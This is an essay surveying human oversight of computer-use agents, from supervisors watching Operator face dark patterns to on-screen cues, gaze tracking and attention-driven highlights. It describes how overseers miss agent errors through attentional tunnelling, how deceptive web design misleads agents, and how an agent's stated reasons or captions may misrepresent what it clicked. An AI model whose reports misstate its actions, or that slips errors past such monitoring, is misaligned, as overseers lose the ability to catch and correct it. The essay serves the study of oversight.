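The paper's table of avoidance rates has no column for an agent whose supervisor approves everything, but the first phase gives a rough substitute. If the videos showed Operator behaving as it had in that phase, a supervisor who approved everything would have scored 100% on the 11 runs in which Operator avoided the pattern. The real supervisors averaged 98% on those runs. The rate for the extra cart item therefore probably rose from 70% to 100% because Operator dealt with the cart properly, so the rise isn't good evidence that people notice more when they supervise.

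The other five tasks are more informative about people, because in those Operator had handed the decision back to them. Supervisors avoided those patterns 54% of the time on average, against 33% for people working alone, with most of the improvement on the two consent boxes. The percentages imply about 28 failures under supervision in the whole experiment, 26 of them in these five tasks. Operator probably helped the supervisors, because its request for confirmation showed them that a decision was due, even if it didn't show them what was wrong. Tang and colleagues observed that participants almost always examined the agent's action when it prompted them.

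Some of the failures are also debatable. In the forced-registration task, the user wanted to comment under a video but had to create an account first. The researchers counted the pattern as avoided only if the person gave up on the comment, and about nine of 12 supervisors failed by that standard. Participants tended to regard registration as normal, and one pointed out that some websites "require you to create login credentials in order to post." Many users would willingly register in order to comment, so a supervisor who lets an agent open an account has accepted a drawback but hasn't necessarily missed anything. The pre-ticked box is a cleaner test because unticking it has no downside and the subscription still goes through.

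OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* reports that Operator's model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer tasks, where people scored 72.4%. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and the help page *ChatGPT agent* now lists that product as no longer available too. So the rates in the table shouldn't be used to predict how often a current agent will be misled by a pre-ticked box.

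Dark patterns still worked on later agents, though. *DECEPTICON* (2025) found every agent it tested highly susceptible, including to examples from real websites, although the leading agents completed more than 99% of control tasks without the patterns. Obstruction, where a site puts hurdles in the user's way, succeeded about 90% of the time or more on average. *SusBench* (2025) offers 313 tasks on 55 real websites for testing both agents and people, which someone could use to repeat the supervision experiment with a newer system.

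### Avoiding more while noticing less

After each task, participants read a definition of deceptive design and answered whether they had seen any. They answered "No" 59% of the time after working alone and 66% of the time after supervising. With 22 people doing eight tasks in each condition, the difference is small, about 12 answers out of 176, but it goes the opposite way from the avoidance rates.

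Tang and colleagues attribute this to how people supervised. People mostly accepted what Operator did until something looked unexpected, and then they often stopped the run. They commonly did so when Operator moved past the terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Someone who stops there avoids the data-sharing clause at the bottom without knowing it exists, and also avoids a pre-ticked box further down the form.

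Operator's competence probably also contributed. If it picks a product without a scarcity claim, the supervisor avoids the claim whether or not she read it. When the researchers sorted participants' explanations for successful supervised runs, they recorded 17 cases in which the person had not noticed the pattern because of the video's pace or the limited view.

Stopping when something looks odd is a reasonable habit, and an overseer can use it without expertise in spotting manipulative design. But it only works if the agent does something odd. It would not help in the museum purchase, where the click on 7 November looks like any other click on a calendar.

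The experiment also can't show how often this habit causes false alarms, because every website contained a dark pattern, which left no sound runs to test. A supervisor who rejected every subscription would have done very well on the subscription tasks. The results could therefore reflect either better judgement or a greater readiness to stop.

The questionnaire may also have made everyone more suspicious. The researchers did not tell participants in advance that the study was about dark patterns, but the questionnaire after the first task defined deceptive design, which was a strong hint. This affected both conditions, so the comparison is still useful. People who use an agent at home without such a reminder might do worse in both.

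### What supervisors say they missed

The interviews suggest that supervisors noticed less because they focused on what Operator selected, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Four participants said they had attended only to the item Operator selected and had overlooked emotional wording or scarcity claims on other products. Two inspected only the tab that Operator opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted Operator's choice of trash bags, but later went back to the website and thought the bags might be too small.

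Some of these accounts should worry an overseer more than others. Missing a better product or accepting a bag of the wrong size harms her, while missing a scarcity claim on a product the agent didn't buy does not. Answers to the questionnaire don't distinguish these cases because its only question is whether the person saw anything deceptive. An overseer who ignored irrelevant products would report less deception than someone who had shopped through all of them, even if she checked the purchase itself well.

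The researchers inferred where people looked from interviews and questionnaires, without eye tracking. The participant who said "I did not even see other ones" may not have looked at the other products on the screen, or may have looked without taking them in. The products may also never have appeared on her screen. A participant working alone could scroll down the page, but a supervisor saw only the parts that Operator had scrolled to when the researchers made the video. The first two explanations are failures of attention, but the third is a limit of the display that concentrating harder won't fix. Gaze data could help distinguish between them, and a later study of oversight in programming, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), recorded it.

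Most participants shifted their attention between the text panel and the browser panel, although some relied on the text alone. Eight described switching back and forth, often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. The recordings may have made this worse than it would be in ordinary use, because they left out the long waits in which a live viewer could catch up. However, participants could pause the recordings, while a live viewer can't go back to a moment they missed.

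Thirteen participants said they had to guess why Operator had done something. One asked why it had bought a particular product and guessed that the product was the cheapest. Operator reported its actions but did not show its reasons by default, so even someone who read the text panel carefully could not have learned them. Tang and colleagues argue that interpreting the agent took effort that people could have used to examine the page. That is plausible, but the experiment did not compare Operator with a version that showed its reasons.

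Later products disclosed more. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that Operator's successor provides visible reasoning and a record of all its actions. This should reduce the overseer's guesswork, but it also adds more to read while the browser keeps changing, and the stated reasons may be wrong.

### Moving the explanation onto the page

Tang and colleagues propose removing the split. An interface could put highlights and the agent's reasons on the web page, next to the elements they concern, along with a compact timeline and easy ways to pause or undo. Overlays could also show which sections the agent had read, which options it had considered, and which manipulative elements it had flagged or overlooked. The researchers did not build or test any of this, so the argument for it is based on the complaints about switching and what is known about attention.

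The idea looks good for the museum ticket. With a label reading "Select 14 November" attached to a calendar cell that contains the number 7, the overseer can see the contradiction in one place, without having to remember the date as she looks from one panel to the other. She still has to notice it in time, so the label would have to stay visible for longer than the calendar, which is on screen for only a second.

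The pre-ticked box is harder to label because an agent that ignores it takes no action for a label to explain. An overlay that marked the sections the agent had read would help somewhat, because supervisors already treated unread terms as a reason to stop. Marking what the agent overlooked would require software that recognises what the agent did not. In the first phase, no agent explicitly recognised more than six of the 16 dark patterns. Two agents noticed the ticked box and left it alone, one reasoning that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". If the same model decides what to highlight, the box may well stay unmarked. A separate detector could do better, but supervisors would then depend on its hit rate.

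Highlights could also make tunnelling worse. Supervisors already looked too much at the product Operator had chosen, and an outline around it would attract still more attention, as the outlines on the surgeons' camera view seem to have done. Marking a few alternatives that the agent rejected, with their prices and sizes, might counteract this, but it would also give supervisors more to look at.

The researchers counted 25 suggestions from participants that the agent should ask before deciding when it lacked important information, and only one request to highlight unsafe information. But nobody in the study had seen the overlays, and people don't always know what would help them. The researchers could test whether overlays help by showing some participants the existing videos and others the same videos with the explanations moved onto the page. They could also add runs on honest websites to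 both sets, so that needless stops count against the supervisor.

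## Marking clicks, keystrokes and targets on the screen

Tang and colleagues proposed moving the agent's explanation into overlays on the page, but they never built them. Most of the parts needed already exist. Makers of software tutorials have marked clicks and keystrokes for years, and some testing tools now do it automatically. The experiments on these cues tested people who were learning a program or following a lecture, so they are indirect evidence of how the cues would affect people overseeing an agent.

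### Seven kinds of cue

People sometimes mark clicks, keystrokes and targets on screenshots by hand. A program has to draw the marks if every step of a long run is to have them, and each mark design needs different data.

| Cue | What the viewer sees | Data it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click ring | A circle that flashes where the click lands | Time and coordinates of the click | Appears too late for a live viewer to step in |
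| Outline | A box around the button, link or field | Position and size of the element at that moment | Surrounds the wrong element if the page has moved |
| Keystroke label | The names of the keys, often in a corner | A log of key presses | Exposes a password, or hides a typing error if it masks the text |
| Caption near the cursor | A few words that name the action | Type of action, name of the target, coordinates | Covers whatever is next to the target |
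| Zoom | One part of the page, enlarged | A rectangle and a start and end time | Pushes the rest of the page out of view |
| Dimming | One bright region on a darkened page | The same as for zoom | Makes everything outside the region harder to read |
| Timeline marker | A tick or chapter title on the video's time bar | A time and a title | Leads viewers to skip what happens between markers |

Playwright, a tool for operating browsers from code, can mark actions and their targets while it records. Playwright's *class screencast* describes an optional marker at the point of the action, a box around the target element and a title that names the action, all of which fade after a set time. *Screencast*, a copy of the tool's release notes, lists "agentic video receipts" among the new features, so the developers evidently expect agents to use recordings as proof of their work.

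An outline is harder to get right than a ring. A Playwright script usually names the element it wants to click, so the tool can get that element's edges from the browser. An agent that works from screenshots supplies only a point, so the software has to find the element under it. Timing matters here. In the museum run, the calendar moved down a row just before the click, so the software would outline 14 November if it used the agent's last screenshot. The overseer needs to see 7 November outlined, which happens if the software queries the browser at the moment of the click.

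Captions have a similar problem. Suppose an agent gives its reason for a click as "select 14 November" but clicks on the 7. If a program attaches that reason to the best-matching text on the page, the caption appears on the 14, next to the click, and seems to confirm the agent's account. Placing the caption at the click's coordinates puts it on the 7, where a reviewer can see the mismatch.

Matching words to places on a screen is difficult. *Generating Narrated Lecture Videos from Slides with Synchronized Highlights* (Holmberg, 2025) reports that matching can fail on lecture slides when a term appears twice, the slide abbreviates what the narrator says in full, or text-recognition software misreads a symbol. A language model that also received the surrounding narration did much better than plain text matching. Its F1 score, which combines the share of correct places it found with the share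 of its choices that were correct, was above 92% on 1,000 hand-labelled examples. A web page with two "Continue" buttons is ambiguous in the same way, but the coordinates in the log show which one the agent clicked.

Timing also depends on whether the overseer is watching live. A recording already includes the click, so the software can show the outline a second before it. In a live view, the software could do that only by delaying the click, which would slow the agent down.

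Playwright's *Video Recording* describes a command that inserts a full-screen chapter card over a blurred background and marks that position in the video. A card reading "Payment" would help an overseer find the right part of a long recording. But the card covers the page while it is up, so a badly timed one could hide what she needs to check.

### Recovering the clicks from a video

Many recordings come without any log. *AutoCue* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that works out the missing inputs from the picture and sound. The system was developed for tutorials in Autodesk Maya, a 3D modelling program in which a double-click or a held key can change what an action does.

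The researchers first watched eight learners follow a Maya tutorial. All eight rewound after missing an input. Five mistook a double-click for a single click, so the window they needed didn't open.

AutoCue samples the video every half second and compares neighbouring frames. When enough of the picture has changed, it crops the changed area, such as a newly opened menu, and reads any text there. It also transcribes what the instructor said around that time. It sends all this to a language model, GPT-5.4, with a list of possible inputs that the researchers drew from Maya's official documentation. The model must choose one input from the list or answer that there was no interaction, and give a short reason and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

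AutoCue then draws a mouse icon near the cursor, with the pressed button highlighted and circles that distinguish single from double clicks. Pressed keys appear at the bottom of the screen. When the instructor held a key while using the mouse, the key and the mouse icon appear together, because Luo and colleagues had found that existing tutorials often put them in different corners. Inputs with a confidence score of at least 0.80 go straight into the finished video, and the rest go into an editable file for a person to check.

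To test the detector, two expert instructors marked the important steps in 30 clips, about 45 minutes of video in total. Luo and colleagues report a recall of 95.1% (the share of events AutoCue found) and a precision of 96.9% (the share of its cues that were right). The recall seems slightly high, because it includes 97 of 102 events, while the precision is based on only 94 correct cues. AutoCue probably found the other three events but labelled them wrongly. Counting only correct cues gives a recall of 92%.

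A more serious limit is that both figures cover only events with clear feedback on the screen, such as a menu or dialog opening. Such events made up about 40% of the steps the instructors considered important. The rest were mostly changes to the shape or selection of a 3D object, which AutoCue leaves to a human editor.

AutoCue missed some menus that opened and closed between two samples, especially in sped-up footage. In other cases it detected the right dialog but reported the wrong input, because Maya offers more than one way to open that dialog.

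Luo and colleagues also tested a tutorial on modelling a cup, with and without cues, on two groups of 12 Maya users. The group that saw the cues finished in a median of 1,067 seconds, against 1,404 for the other group, and had a median of three breakdowns (rewinding or getting stuck), against seven. Their ratings of ease, effort and satisfaction also favoured the cues, but with groups this small the differences in ratings could be chance. AutoCue generated only 13 of the 24 cues in the video, and an instructor with over 20 years of experience added the other 11. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a complete set of cues helps people copy a procedure, but little evidence of what AutoCue's own cues achieve without an expert.

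Even in this carefully edited video, two participants said the cues were sometimes too large or badly timed, and mentioned one that covered part of a menu. An experienced user wanted only the click positions marked. A covered menu is a bigger problem for someone overseeing an agent than for a learner, because it may hide the agent's wrong choice.

With an agent, most of AutoCue's inference is unnecessary because the action log already records what the agent did, including whether it opened a dialog through a menu or a shortcut. Comparing frames would still be useful for detecting how the page responded, which a log of inputs doesn't show. The software could then, for example, draw a hollow ring for a click on an unresponsive button.

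### Why cues help people learn

Researchers on learning call the use of such marks signalling or cueing. According to the signalling principle, people learn better when a lesson directs their attention to its important parts. The cues add no new information, as *Using commonly-available technologies to create online multimedia lessons* explains. The benefit is usually explained by cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a small amount in mind at once. Searching the screen for the tool the narrator just mentioned uses up some of that capacity, and a red frame around the tool saves the learner the search.

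In *The more total cognitive load is reduced by cues*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) combined 32 articles with 3,597 participants. They report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. Cues improved retention, the ability to recall what the lesson said, by 0.27, which means the average learner with cues remembered more than about 61% of learners without them did. Cues also improved transfer, the ability to apply the lesson to a new problem, by 0.34. Reported mental load fell by only 0.11.

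These small effects may be even smaller. In *Is it not too redundant?*, Désiron, Endres and Schneider (2026) cite a later synthesis of five meta-analyses that put the overall effect below 0.2. They also describe several experiments in which particular designs had little effect. In one, zooming in on key steps of a biology animation changed neither retention nor mental load. Comprehension scores were higher with the zoom, but the benefit depended on how much exposure learners had to the animation. In another study, darkening everything except the important element made no difference to learning.

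In one experiment, 101 students watched a 23-minute screen recording about Photoshop, which came in five versions with the same narration. The first version had only labels with the names of tools. Each later version added more marks, starting with red frames around tools in the toolbar, then frames around the labels, a frame around the workspace, and finally frames around smaller areas within it. With more marks, students remembered the material better, applied it better to new problems, and reported wasting less effort on how it was presented, even though the screen became fairly busy. But they couldn't pause or rewind the video, which probably made the frames more useful than they would be to someone reviewing a recording at her own pace.

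A tutorial's author also knows which parts matter and frames them, and the test afterwards covers those parts. An agent's software frames the places where the agent acted, but the mistake may be somewhere else. A cue could easily help an overseer remember what the agent did while making her less likely to notice what it overlooked, as may have happened to the surgeons with outlines on their camera view. A researcher could test this with learners by putting an error outside the red frame and counting how many people notice it.

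### Showing the region, then the item

A small ring on a large page is easy to miss, so some designers guide the viewer in two stages. In *Look Over There! Dynamic Visual Guidance for AI-Narrated Slides*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2026) argue that a highlight shows which item matters, but that the viewer still has to find the right part of a crowded slide. Their system first zooms to the region being discussed, then highlights items inside it as the narrator mentions them. To preserve some context, it opens with the whole slide and leaves a margin of at least 30% around each region.

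Twenty-four students watched two narrated lessons of about five and a half minutes each on their own phones, one with this guidance and one with still slides. They rated the workload at 4.53 on a scale from 1 to 10 with guidance and 5.74 without it. On a comprehension test, they scored 6.54 out of 9 with guidance and 5.54 without it. A day later they scored 5.12 out of 8 with guidance and 4.46 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

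Every guided lesson had both the zoom and highlights, so separating their effects would take further groups that saw only one or the other. Lian and colleagues credit much of the benefit to the zoom because the biggest improvement was in whether people knew where to look, but highlights also show people where to look. Zooming is also less useful on a desktop monitor than on the phones in the study, because enlarging a slide on a six-inch screen makes small text readable.

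Fifteen of the 24 participants complained of losing the overview while the picture was zoomed in, and some suggested a small map of the whole slide in a corner. This is an inconvenience in a lecture, but an overseer who sees only the enlarged part of a checkout page can't check the rest. The highlights were also less accurate than the zooms. On the slides in the experiment, 12% of the ratings for highlight position fell below the level at which the target was still unambiguous. A computer-use agent's coordinates should mark clicks more accurately, but they don't help mark something the agent never clicked.

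### The box nobody touched

In another invented example, a man asks an agent to buy one theatre ticket for €42. The checkout page has a pre-ticked box, "Ticket insurance, €4.90", a little above the payment button. The agent fills in his name and e-mail address, leaves the box ticked and clicks "Pay €46.90".

Software that attaches cues to actions marks every action in this run correctly. It frames each field as the agent fills it in, flashes a ring on the payment button and shows the caption "Pay". It doesn't mark the insurance box because no action touched it. In a plain recording, the overseer might have noticed the box while looking over the page. With the cues added, the payment button is the brightest thing on the screen, even though it works as it should. Dimming the surroundings would darken the box, and zooming in tightly on the button could cut the box out of the picture.

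Marking the target of an action is easy once the target element is known. Playwright's *Debugging Tools* describes a command that outlines any element on a page. But the command has to be given the element, and the log of actions doesn't record which one it was.

To find the box, the software needs a list of the controls on the page, including any below the visible part. It also has to compare the page at loading with the page just before payment, to check that the box was already ticked and that nobody changed it. It has to do this before the agent presses the button, or the overseer will learn about the insurance after paying for it.

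A simple rule would mark every control that already had a value and that the agent left alone. Suppose the agent sets five of the form's eight controls, leaving a country menu set to the Netherlands, a quantity of 1 and the insurance box. The rule marks all three, but the marks on the country and quantity are false alarms. After a few dozen checkouts like this, the overseer may well stop looking at the marks.

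A rule that marks only controls that add to the price would leave just the insurance marked. It would miss the pre-ticked consent to advertising in Tang and colleagues' experiment, because consenting cost nothing. Catching both requires software that can read a label and determine whether the choice spends money, shares data or commits the user to something. The software will sometimes be wrong, so the marks will have their own hit rate and false-alarm rate.

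The software also needs information about what the user wants. If he asked for "no extras", the ticked box contradicts the instruction. If he asked only for a ticket, the agent has assumed that he wants insurance or, more likely, has not considered it. Some people do want insurance, so a red outline marking the ticked box as an error would also assume a preference the user hasn't stated, just as the website does.

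Some omissions involve controls that never appeared on the screen, so the software can't mark them. For example, if an agent buys tickets for a member of a theatre but never opens the link to the member discount, a list of the controls on the checkout page won't include the discount. To catch this, the software would have to start from a list of what the task requires, such as "use my membership", and look for evidence that the agent did each thing.

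*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

One possible reason is that noticing something and judging it are separate steps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides monitoring into three questions: whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer detects it, and whether she interprets it correctly. An outline around the insurance box helps her detect it, but to judge it she needs a caption she can check against the page and the instruction, such as "Already ticked when the page loaded. Adds €4.90. Not in your request."

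## Highlights that respond to the viewer's attention

An outline around the insurance box doesn't help if the overseer never looks at it. With an eye tracker, software could check where she is looking and add a highlight only when she seems to have missed something. Researchers have tried versions of this on people who monitored simulated drones or played a shooting game. Older experiments show that a cue can make people worse at noticing things it doesn't mark. None of the participants supervised a computer-use agent, so this evidence is indirect.

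### What an eye tracker can tell

Eyes move in jumps, and people take in most visual detail during the brief rests in between, called fixations. An eye tracker records only screen coordinates, so software has to identify the fixations. In *Understanding and Predicting Temporal Visual Attention Influenced by Dynamic Highlights*, Wu and Feit (2025) recorded 250 gaze positions a second and counted a fixation when the gaze stayed within about 25 pixels for at least 50 milliseconds. They also drew an invisible box around each icon and counted a fixation inside the box as a look at that icon.

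Time to first fixation is the time between a change on screen and the first fixation inside the changed item's box. Viewing time is the total duration of all fixations inside the box, and revisits are the times the gaze leaves and comes back. Suppose the museum's calendar cell turns dark 31.2 seconds into the run. The overseer's gaze lands on it at 31.9 seconds, leaves at 32.2 and doesn't return. Her time to first fixation is 0.7 seconds and her viewing time is 0.3 seconds.

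These numbers don't show whether she realised that the date was wrong. She may have been thinking about something else, like the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla and missed it, or she may have read "7" correctly and forgotten that she had asked for the 14th. Long viewing times are ambiguous too, because people look longer at things they are checking carefully and at things that confuse them. She may also have noticed the change without looking directly at it, since people can see a large flash out of the corner of an eye. Gaze data is most useful for ruling things out. For example, if she never looked near the date, she can't have read it.

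### Yellow icons on a drone display

*Enhancing Saliency Prediction in Monitoring Tasks* (Wu and Feit, 2024) gives a first, short account of an experiment in which participants watched a dashboard for four delivery drones, each with eight icons and a value under each icon. A situation was critical if a drone's battery fell below 10%, its wind speed rose above 10 metres a second, a rotor stopped or it entered a no-fly zone. Participants had to press the space bar when they noticed a critical situation, while keeping track of all the other values. In about half of the critical situations, the icon concerned got a yellow background, the only type of highlight in the experiment.

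People looked at the critical icon sooner when it was yellow, on average about a second after the highlight appeared. Highlights did not significantly affect the number of fixations on the icon, viewing time or revisits.

The 2025 paper analyses the experiment more fully, apparently with the same 28 people, most of whom had never flown a drone. Each person did four five-minute sessions containing 64 critical situations in total, 33 of them highlighted. Now and then the display froze and participants had to give the values of two icons, which tested how well they were following the rest of the screen.

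| Average per person | Highlighted | Not highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Critical situations detected | 96.2% | 74.8% |
| Response time | 1.33 s | 5.16 s |
| Fixations on the critical icon | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Fixations on the icons in the questions | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Gaze shifts between icons, per second | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Score on the questions, from 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The average participant missed about one of the 33 highlighted situations and eight of the 31 that were not highlighted. False alarms were rare, at 2.7% of the intervals in which nothing was wrong. But gaze data showed that people looked around less while a highlight was on and fixated on the other icons about half as often.

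Their answers to the questions were hardly worse, but this is weak evidence that the highlights did no harm. Only five of the 20 question screens appeared during a highlighted situation, and a rough calculation from the averages and spreads suggests that the data are compatible with a true loss of ten percentage points.

The two papers differ on what happens after the first look. The 2025 analysis found significantly fewer fixations and revisits and shorter viewing times for highlighted icons, while the 2024 analysis found no difference. The two analyses may have selected or filtered the trials differently. The 2025 paper's viewing times also look too long, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size. The paper reports 8.0 seconds of a 15-second interval on a critical icon without a highlight, although its gaze data give that icon only about a tenth of people's attention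 in the first five seconds.

More importantly, the 75% hit rate without highlights may be lower than it would be on a plain display. Every session mixed highlighted and unhighlighted situations, so participants may have learned to wait for yellow and searched less carefully. In that case, part of the 21-point gap comes from participants missing more of the unhighlighted situations, not from catching more of the highlighted ones.

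### Predicting where people look

Wu and Feit also built a model to predict how a highlight shifts attention from moment to moment. They first merged everyone's fixations for each frame of the display into a heat map. They then calculated each icon's share of the heat, which they call normalised saliency:

NS(icon, time) = heat on that icon at that time ÷ total heat on all 32 icons at that time

If people spread their attention evenly, each icon would get 1/32 of it, or about 3%. When an icon was highlighted, its share of attention reached about 50% within the first second, but after five seconds it got little more than an unhighlighted one. Critical icons without a highlight rose only to about 10%.

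The Highlight-Informed Saliency Model (HISM) predicts this share for one icon at a time. One part of the model processes an image of the whole display and the icon's location. Another processes a timeline of when the highlight was on and, in the best version, the icon's recent values, such as a falling battery level. A small neural network combines their outputs into a number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between that number and the share Wu and Feit measured.

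For highlighted icons, the best version of HISM was off by 0.047 on average. TASED-Net, a model for predicting attention to video, was off by 0.115 and largely missed the sudden rise and fall. For unhighlighted icons, the best version of HISM was off by 0.035, slightly better than the 0.041 of the strongest existing model. But the true values for these icons were mostly between 0.03 and 0.1, so an error of 0.035 is large. HISM is good at predicting that people will look at a yellow highlight, but an overseer's software would more often need to predict whether she is likely to look at something unmarked, and HISM is much less useful for that.

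Wu and Feit trained and tested the model on gaze from one group of people using one display. The model's output also describes an average viewer, so even a perfectly accurate prediction of 50% wouldn't show whether a particular overseer had looked.

### Training highlights on a simulated viewer

*Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (Klößner, Belo and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the same university, proposes using predicted gaze to decide when a highlight is worth the distraction. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Training with real people would take too long, so the program trains on a simulated viewer of the same drone display.

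The state of the simulation has three parts: the actual value of each of the 32 icons, the value the viewer believes each one has, and which icons have a highlight. An action sets the highlight for every icon to on or off, which allows more than four billion combinations. The viewer starts with correct beliefs and a display without highlights. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The drones fly on for a moment and their values change.
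2. The program turns on the highlights it has chosen.
3. A gaze model looks at an image of the display and estimates how likely the viewer is to look at each icon next. The simulation picks one icon at random using those probabilities.
4. The viewer's belief about that icon becomes correct. Her other beliefs stay as they were, so they go out of date as the drones' values change.

The program's reward is always zero or negative:

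R = −Σ w × |actual value − believed value| − H × number of highlights

The sum runs over all 32 icons. The weight w reflects how important a value is, and is 100 for a rotor but 1 for the distance to the destination. H is the penalty for showing one highlight for one step, which Klößner and colleagues set at 500. If a rotor stops, its value goes from 1 to 0, and the reward is 100 lower for each step that the viewer doesn't know. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, a highlight that lasts one step raises the total reward only if she notices the rotor more than five steps sooner because of it. A standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, repeats such runs and adjusts the program towards highlights that raise the reward in the long run.

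Klößner and colleagues have not tested the program on people. They suggest that it can outperform fixed rules, based on examples of its behaviour. In one example, a drone's broken rotor recovers just as the wind becomes dangerous. The program highlights the rotor, and the simulated viewer happens to look at the wind speed first and the rotor next. The program then removes the highlight. It does not highlight the wind, which is still dangerous, because the simulated viewer has already looked at the wind speed. In other cases the program left out highlights that would probably have helped.

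The gaze model may be part of the reason. The simulation uses a version of TASED-Net adapted to the drone display. In Wu and Feit's comparison, TASED-Net underestimated how strongly highlights attract attention. HISM couldn't simply replace it, because the simulation requires probabilities for all the icons at once. If the simulated viewer seldom follows a highlight, the program learns that highlights aren't worth using. Klößner and colleagues recognise this sensitivity to the gaze model and plan to study it.

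The simulation also treats one look at something as enough to understand it fully, which is too generous. The reward depends only on what the viewer knows, so a real overseer who sees the wind speed but fails to act on it would get no reminder.

For the museum ticket, the scheme would compare a believed date of 14 November with the actual date of 7 November and find a large difference. But software that has both dates has already found the error and could stop the agent before it pays. Scheduling highlights makes more sense when the software has imprecise signs of several possible problems and the overseer has time to look into only a few.

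### Waiting for a missed look

Another approach is to measure the viewer's gaze as she works. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested this on 25 students, most of them with military training, who commanded a simulated convoy through hostile territory. Three drones scouted ahead, and the commander could stop the convoy, send it by another route or reassign the drones. An eye tracker recorded the commander's gaze on the main map display. When something important happened, such as the loss of a drone, the system showed a message, changed a colour or made a red box blink only if the commander didn't look at the relevant area within three seconds.

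Each participant did one mission with this system and one without, in varying order. The score out of 100 combined the convoy's remaining health (50%), the time taken (35%) and the reporting of late air strikes (15%). Scores were higher with the system (p = 0.013), but only among participants who started without it. Those who started with the system scored about the same on both missions.

Jei and colleagues suggest that people need some experience before the cues help. A simpler explanation is that the cues and practice each add about the same number of points. People who get the cues in their second mission would then gain from both, while people who get them first would score about the same in both missions, because practice would make up for losing the cues. The results fit this explanation, and if it is right, the cues did help beginners. Jei and colleagues recommend using a separate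 group for each condition, which would remove the effect of practice from the comparison.

The cues did not significantly shorten the time people took to make their first decision after an interruption. In interviews, 88% of participants said they hadn't noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues take this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive, and mention research suggesting that unnoticed information can influence decisions. The fact that so few participants noticed the cues also makes it harder to explain how the cues raised the scores.

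People looked at the convoy's health bar for a median of 19 seconds in total without the system and 13 seconds with it. Jei and colleagues think this is because the convoy took more damage without the system, which gave people more reason to check the bar. If so, the longer viewing time resulted from poor performance, not better monitoring.

The experiment also can't show that eye tracking was necessary. It compared cues for missed events with no cues, but didn't test giving a cue for every event, regardless of where participants had looked. Eye tracking also has practical drawbacks. The analysis excluded one mission from each of two participants because the tracker could not be calibrated properly.

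### Keeping quiet when uncertain

The systems described so far start with information about what is important and have to determine whether to point it out. *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents OLIVE, an agent for a shooting game played in a headset. About 30% of the ships in the game are enemies, and OLIVE first has to work out which ones the player regards as enemies.

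OLIVE combines three kinds of evidence about each ship: how much it looks like earlier targets, whether the player shot it, and her brain's electrical response when she first looked at it. It starts from the log-odds that any ship is an enemy and adds a term for each kind of evidence. During play it also estimates how reliable the shots and the brain signals are, so noisy ones count for less. It doesn't treat a ship the player hasn't shot as harmless, because she may not have got to it yet.

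OLIVE bases the strength of its cues on the resulting probabilities. It compares the probability of the ship at the 90th percentile with that of the median ship and shows no cues if the gap is too small. Otherwise, ships above the median get faint cues that grow stronger with their probability, and the top four get strong ones. Cues include lines towards ships outside the player's view, outlines around visible ships and some help with aiming.

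Li and colleagues first replayed recorded games from 57 players. In 97% of 90-second rounds, OLIVE's top four ships settled into being all enemies, after 28 seconds on average. When people played with it live, this took about 75 seconds of a 120-second round. The table shows how many targets each group then shot per minute, converted from the paper's figures. In the second live experiment, the enemies changed appearance without warning partway through each round, and the figures cover the time after the change.

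| Group | First live experiment, early → late rounds | Second live experiment, early → late rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 6.7 → 7.6 | 12.5 → 14.0 |
| OLIVE without brain signals | 4.8 → 6.1 | 12.9 → 14.9 |
| Full OLIVE | 4.6 → 6.5 | 11.8 → 16.0 |
| Cues from the true answers | 2.8 → 4.3 | 21.6 → 24.4 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that players improved most within a session when they used the full system. But in the first experiment, players without help shot more targets than those with OLIVE, both early and late. The groups had only 8 to 13 players each and may have differed in skill, although the researchers balanced them by earlier performance. In a rough test on the published averages, the difference in improvement between full OLIVE and no help had a p-value of about 0.10 in the first experiment and about 0.01 in the second. So the system may help people adapt when targets change,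 but the evidence that it makes them better than unaided players is weak.

Nobody played a version of OLIVE that gave cues all the time, so the experiments don't show whether withholding cues helped. The rule also checks only how far apart the probabilities are, not whether they are right. After the enemies changed appearance, full OLIVE needed 54 seconds on average before its top four were reliably correct again. During that time, it could have ranked a wrong answer well above the rest. Software that watches an agent could likewise mark a harmless field with high confidence, or fail to mark a wrong date because the agent's account sounds certain.

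### What a cue costs everything else

Experiments from around 2000 tested whether cues make people miss other things. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) asked 16 people, half of them soldiers, to search images of hilly terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines. The images surrounded them in a virtual-reality room. For half the targets, an arrow pointed the way and turned into a marker once the target came into view. Occasionally the terrain also contained a nuclear device. Participants had been told to report it before anything else, but they did not expect it at that moment.

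The arrows helped people find the ordinary targets but made them more likely to miss the nuclear device, even though it had higher priority. For an overseer, this is worse than missing an unimportant detail, because the unmarked target mattered most.

People found the device somewhat more often when the marker lay over the target than when it stayed in a fixed place in their view. This modestly supports Tang and colleagues' idea of moving an agent's explanations from a side panel onto the page, but suggests that doing so would reduce tunnelling without eliminating it.

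In a follow-up experiment, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel flew a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets with cues that were correct either always or 75% of the time. The less reliable cues helped less with expected targets, but they also drew less attention away from unexpected ones. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) also found that people noticed more of the unexpected targets next to a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable.

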